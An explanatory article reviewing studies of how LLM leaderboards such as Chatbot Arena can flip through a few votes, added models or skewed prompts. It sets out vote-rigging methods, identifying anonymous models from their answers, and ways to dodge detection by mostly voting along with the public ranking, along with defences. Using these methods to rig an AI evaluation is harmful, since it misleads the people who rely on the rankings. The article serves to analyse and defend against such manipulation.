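In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

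In each of those votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. Upsets like these have the most influence on a score. A model that loses a battle it had a 95% chance of winning falls 0.95 wins short of its expected total, while a model that loses to an equal falls only 0.5 short.

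Even so, two votes can't change a score much. If a model won 650 of 1,000 battles against opponents that were all equally strong, removing two of its losses would raise its score by about 1 point, while its 95% interval would be about ±23 points. The two GPT-4 versions must therefore have been almost tied. When Huang and colleagues ranked the models by their intervals, using Arena's 2024 rule, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place.

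They also searched for the most damaging votes to remove, which is a much harsher test than removing votes at random. When they removed a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The table shows how many results they had to remove to change the leader in other datasets.

| Dataset | Results removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
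| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The closeness of the competition probably affects a ranking's stability more than who does the judging. The basketball ranking, which involves no voters, was nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, and rankings based on human votes were no more fragile overall than those based on LLM judges. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it had expert judges and carefully designed questions, but it also had only six models, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them.

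### Close scores and few votes per pair

Another experiment supports this explanation. After the researchers deleted all the second-placed model's battles, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. When they deleted the battles of the second- to fifth-placed models, the number rose to 63.

Each pair of models also gets few votes. The Chatbot Arena data covers 64 models, which make 2,016 pairs, with an average of about 28 votes each. Hays and colleagues report that the live site typically has tens to hundreds per pair. In their simulations, adding one copy of a model sometimes raised its best rank by seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories such as coding and expert prompts, which had 30 or fewer votes per pair.

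Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared the effects of removing, adding and reversing votes. On the Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the top model. Searches for such changes can miss the smallest set that works, and they had to remove five votes to change the top model, while Huang and colleagues had to remove only two.

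The overall ranking was more stable than the top position. Even after 30 reversals chosen to disrupt the order as much as possible, about 99% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The rankings were also about 13 times harder to change, on average, when the lower model had to overtake by a statistically clear margin.

### How a third model changes the order

A vote between two models can change the rank of a third, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates all the scores together. The result resembles a Borda count, an election method in which voters rank all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot.

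*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the two methods give the same order if there are unlimited votes and every pair is equally likely to be compared. Both then rank candidates by their average chance of beating the others, so the order can depend on which other candidates are included.

Suppose A beats B in 55 of 100 battles. Then C joins and loses 60 of 100 battles to A and 90 of 100 to B. The table shows each model's average win rate, with its arena score in brackets.

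| Situation | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B | 55% (1,017) | 45% (983) | – | A |
| C joins | 57.5% (1,039) | 67.5% (1,089) | 25% (872) | B |
| 30 voters switch from B to C | 57.5% (1,035) | 52.5% (1,012) | 40% (953) | A |

When C joins, B overtakes A because B beats C much more often than A does, although A still wins most of its battles against B. In the last row, 30 people who had voted for B over C vote for C instead. This puts A back in first place without changing any vote that involves A.

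When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. With enough honest votes, removing a model wouldn't change the order of the others if a single strength per model described the results perfectly, because the stronger of two models would have the better average against any set of rivals. Real models don't fit that description perfectly because each is better at some tasks than others.

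### Moving a model on purpose

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, argue that arenas share the Borda count's known weaknesses. They tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, without changing the live ranking.

| Strategy | What changes | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | People vote against their real preferences, including in battles without the favoured model | 20 places |
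| Strategic nomination | Up to ten copies of another model join the arena | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Extra prompts come from an area where the model does well, and the votes are honest | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting combined | Both of the above | 45 places |

The researchers allowed up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, about 10% of the total. Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2%. Models just below a cluster of slightly higher scores were the easiest to move. Nomination typically moved a model by one to seven places, and the combined strategy raised only nine models by more than ten places.

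The figures for nomination and prompting may be too high, because the researchers reused existing battles instead of collecting new votes. If a model had won a few Hungarian battles by luck, copying those battles repeated the luck, whereas new Hungarian prompts would have tested the model again. The researchers accepted languages with as few as 20 battles, and gains tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer battles. However, they found gains of up to 14 places when they grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or maths instead of language, so luck in rare languages can't be the whole explanation.

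Two earlier studies simulated dishonest voting on about 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that 20,000 new votes raised a model by about four places if the manipulator voted only in battles that included the model, and by about ten if they voted in every battle. Like A in the example, a model could rise without appearing in any of the new battles, in this case by five places. These simulations assumed that the manipulator knew which models were answering.

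Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They estimated that it would take 322 votes to move the fifth-placed model to fourth and 3,127 to move it to first. But the site chooses which models answer each prompt, so a manipulator would have to submit about 18,000 prompts to cast the 322 votes and about 206,000 to cast the 3,127.

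### From a public sample to the live site

Fleisig and colleagues repeated their simulations with vote totals ranging from a quarter to twice the original. Manipulating the same share of votes gave roughly the same gain, so a site with ten times as many votes would need about ten times as many manipulated votes. Arena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so manipulating 2% of them would take over 100,000 votes, compared with 2,000 in the sample.

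This is a rough estimate, since 5 million is 25 times the largest set they tested, and they made the larger sets by resampling the same votes. The earlier study's result is similar, though, since 18,000 prompts for a change of one place is about 1% of 1.7 million votes. Rankings for code and search have closer to 100,000 votes, so the sample is a better guide to those. A newly added model is also easier to move because it has few votes of its own, even if the site has many in total.

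The main simulations leave out two obstacles on the live site. One is that the models are anonymous, so a dishonest voter has to recognise them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could identify a chosen model from its answers with over 95% accuracy. Fleisig and colleagues, using a simpler method, were right only 40–50% of the time for three proprietary models, compared with 25% by chance. Strategic prompting avoids this problem because the voter only has to pick the better answer.

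The other obstacle to manipulation is screening. By January 2025, Chatbot Arena already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote and looked for malicious users. It was also adding login and a test to check that users were human. Its developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but this is only weak evidence that there had been none, since successful attempts might go unnoticed.

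### Making manipulation harder

No defence can stop someone who pays enough real people to vote, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues concentrated on raising the cost:

Total cost = (N/m, rounded up) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + fixed cost

where N is the number of actions, such as prompts or votes, and m is the most that the site allows per account. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are nearly free, which leaves a fixed cost of about $440 for learning to recognise the models. With a limit of 50 prompts per account, 18,000 prompts would require 360 accounts. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, each new one would add about $2.20, or nearly $40,000 in total. Requiring people to log in makes extra accounts more expensive, but may also change who takes part and what they ask.

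A site can also compare each person's votes with the usual pattern. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculated how likely an honest user would be to cast a given set of votes, and flagged users whose votes had a p-value below 0.01. Even if the test worked as intended, it would flag about 1% of honest users, and it would be more likely to flag people with unusual tastes.

A manipulator can avoid suspicion by voting in line with the public ranking in most battles. To counter this, the researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking also copies its errors. Larger alterations make manipulators easier to catch but the public ranking less accurate.

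Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote for a model that had been given at least a 70% chance of losing the battle. With this filter, their best strategies raised a model six or seven places instead of nine or ten. The filter would also discard honest upsets. If one model really wins 75% of its battles against another, the filter would delete all its losses and give it a perfect record in that matchup.

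These methods offer little protection against strategic nomination, which can work even when every voter is honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting how many similar models can join at once and giving less weight to results among weak models. They adapted the harmonic Borda count, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, so adding candidates near the bottom makes little difference.

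Political scientists have documented strategic voting and nomination in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version. In the arena data, the largest gain from strategic nomination fell from 15 places to eight under a partly harmonic formula. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the change mainly prevented extreme cases.

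To counter strategic prompting, a site could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. Submitting many Hungarian prompts would have less effect, but the ranking would no longer reflect how often people ask each kind of question.

Honest voting needs a different safeguard because there are no manipulators to detect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend checking, before publishing a result, whether a few changes would alter it. If so, the site could collect more votes on the models concerned or delay the update.

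### Compared with training on a static test

A developer could add all 14,042 MMLU questions to a model's post-training data with almost no effort, and outsiders would probably never see that data. Manipulating a large arena takes more effort and leaves a record on computers the developer doesn't control.

| | Training on a static test | Rigging arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The model's developer | Anyone who can vote, including a rival |
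| Main cost | Obtaining the questions | Casting thousands of votes despite the site's checks |
| Where the evidence is | The developer's training data | The site's logs |
| Can it happen by accident? | Yes | No |
| Possible correction | Remove the leaked questions or replace the test | Delete the votes and recalculate |

Rigged votes also lose influence as honest votes accumulate, so a manipulator has to keep adding more. By contrast, a model that has memorised a test can keep its advantage as long as people use that test.

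The logs help only if the site examines them and acts on what it finds. Outsiders can't check most of them, so they have to trust Arena much as they must trust developers about training data. Strategic prompting is especially hard to prove, because a group of people promoting a model in Hungarian could look just like a growing number of Hungarian users.
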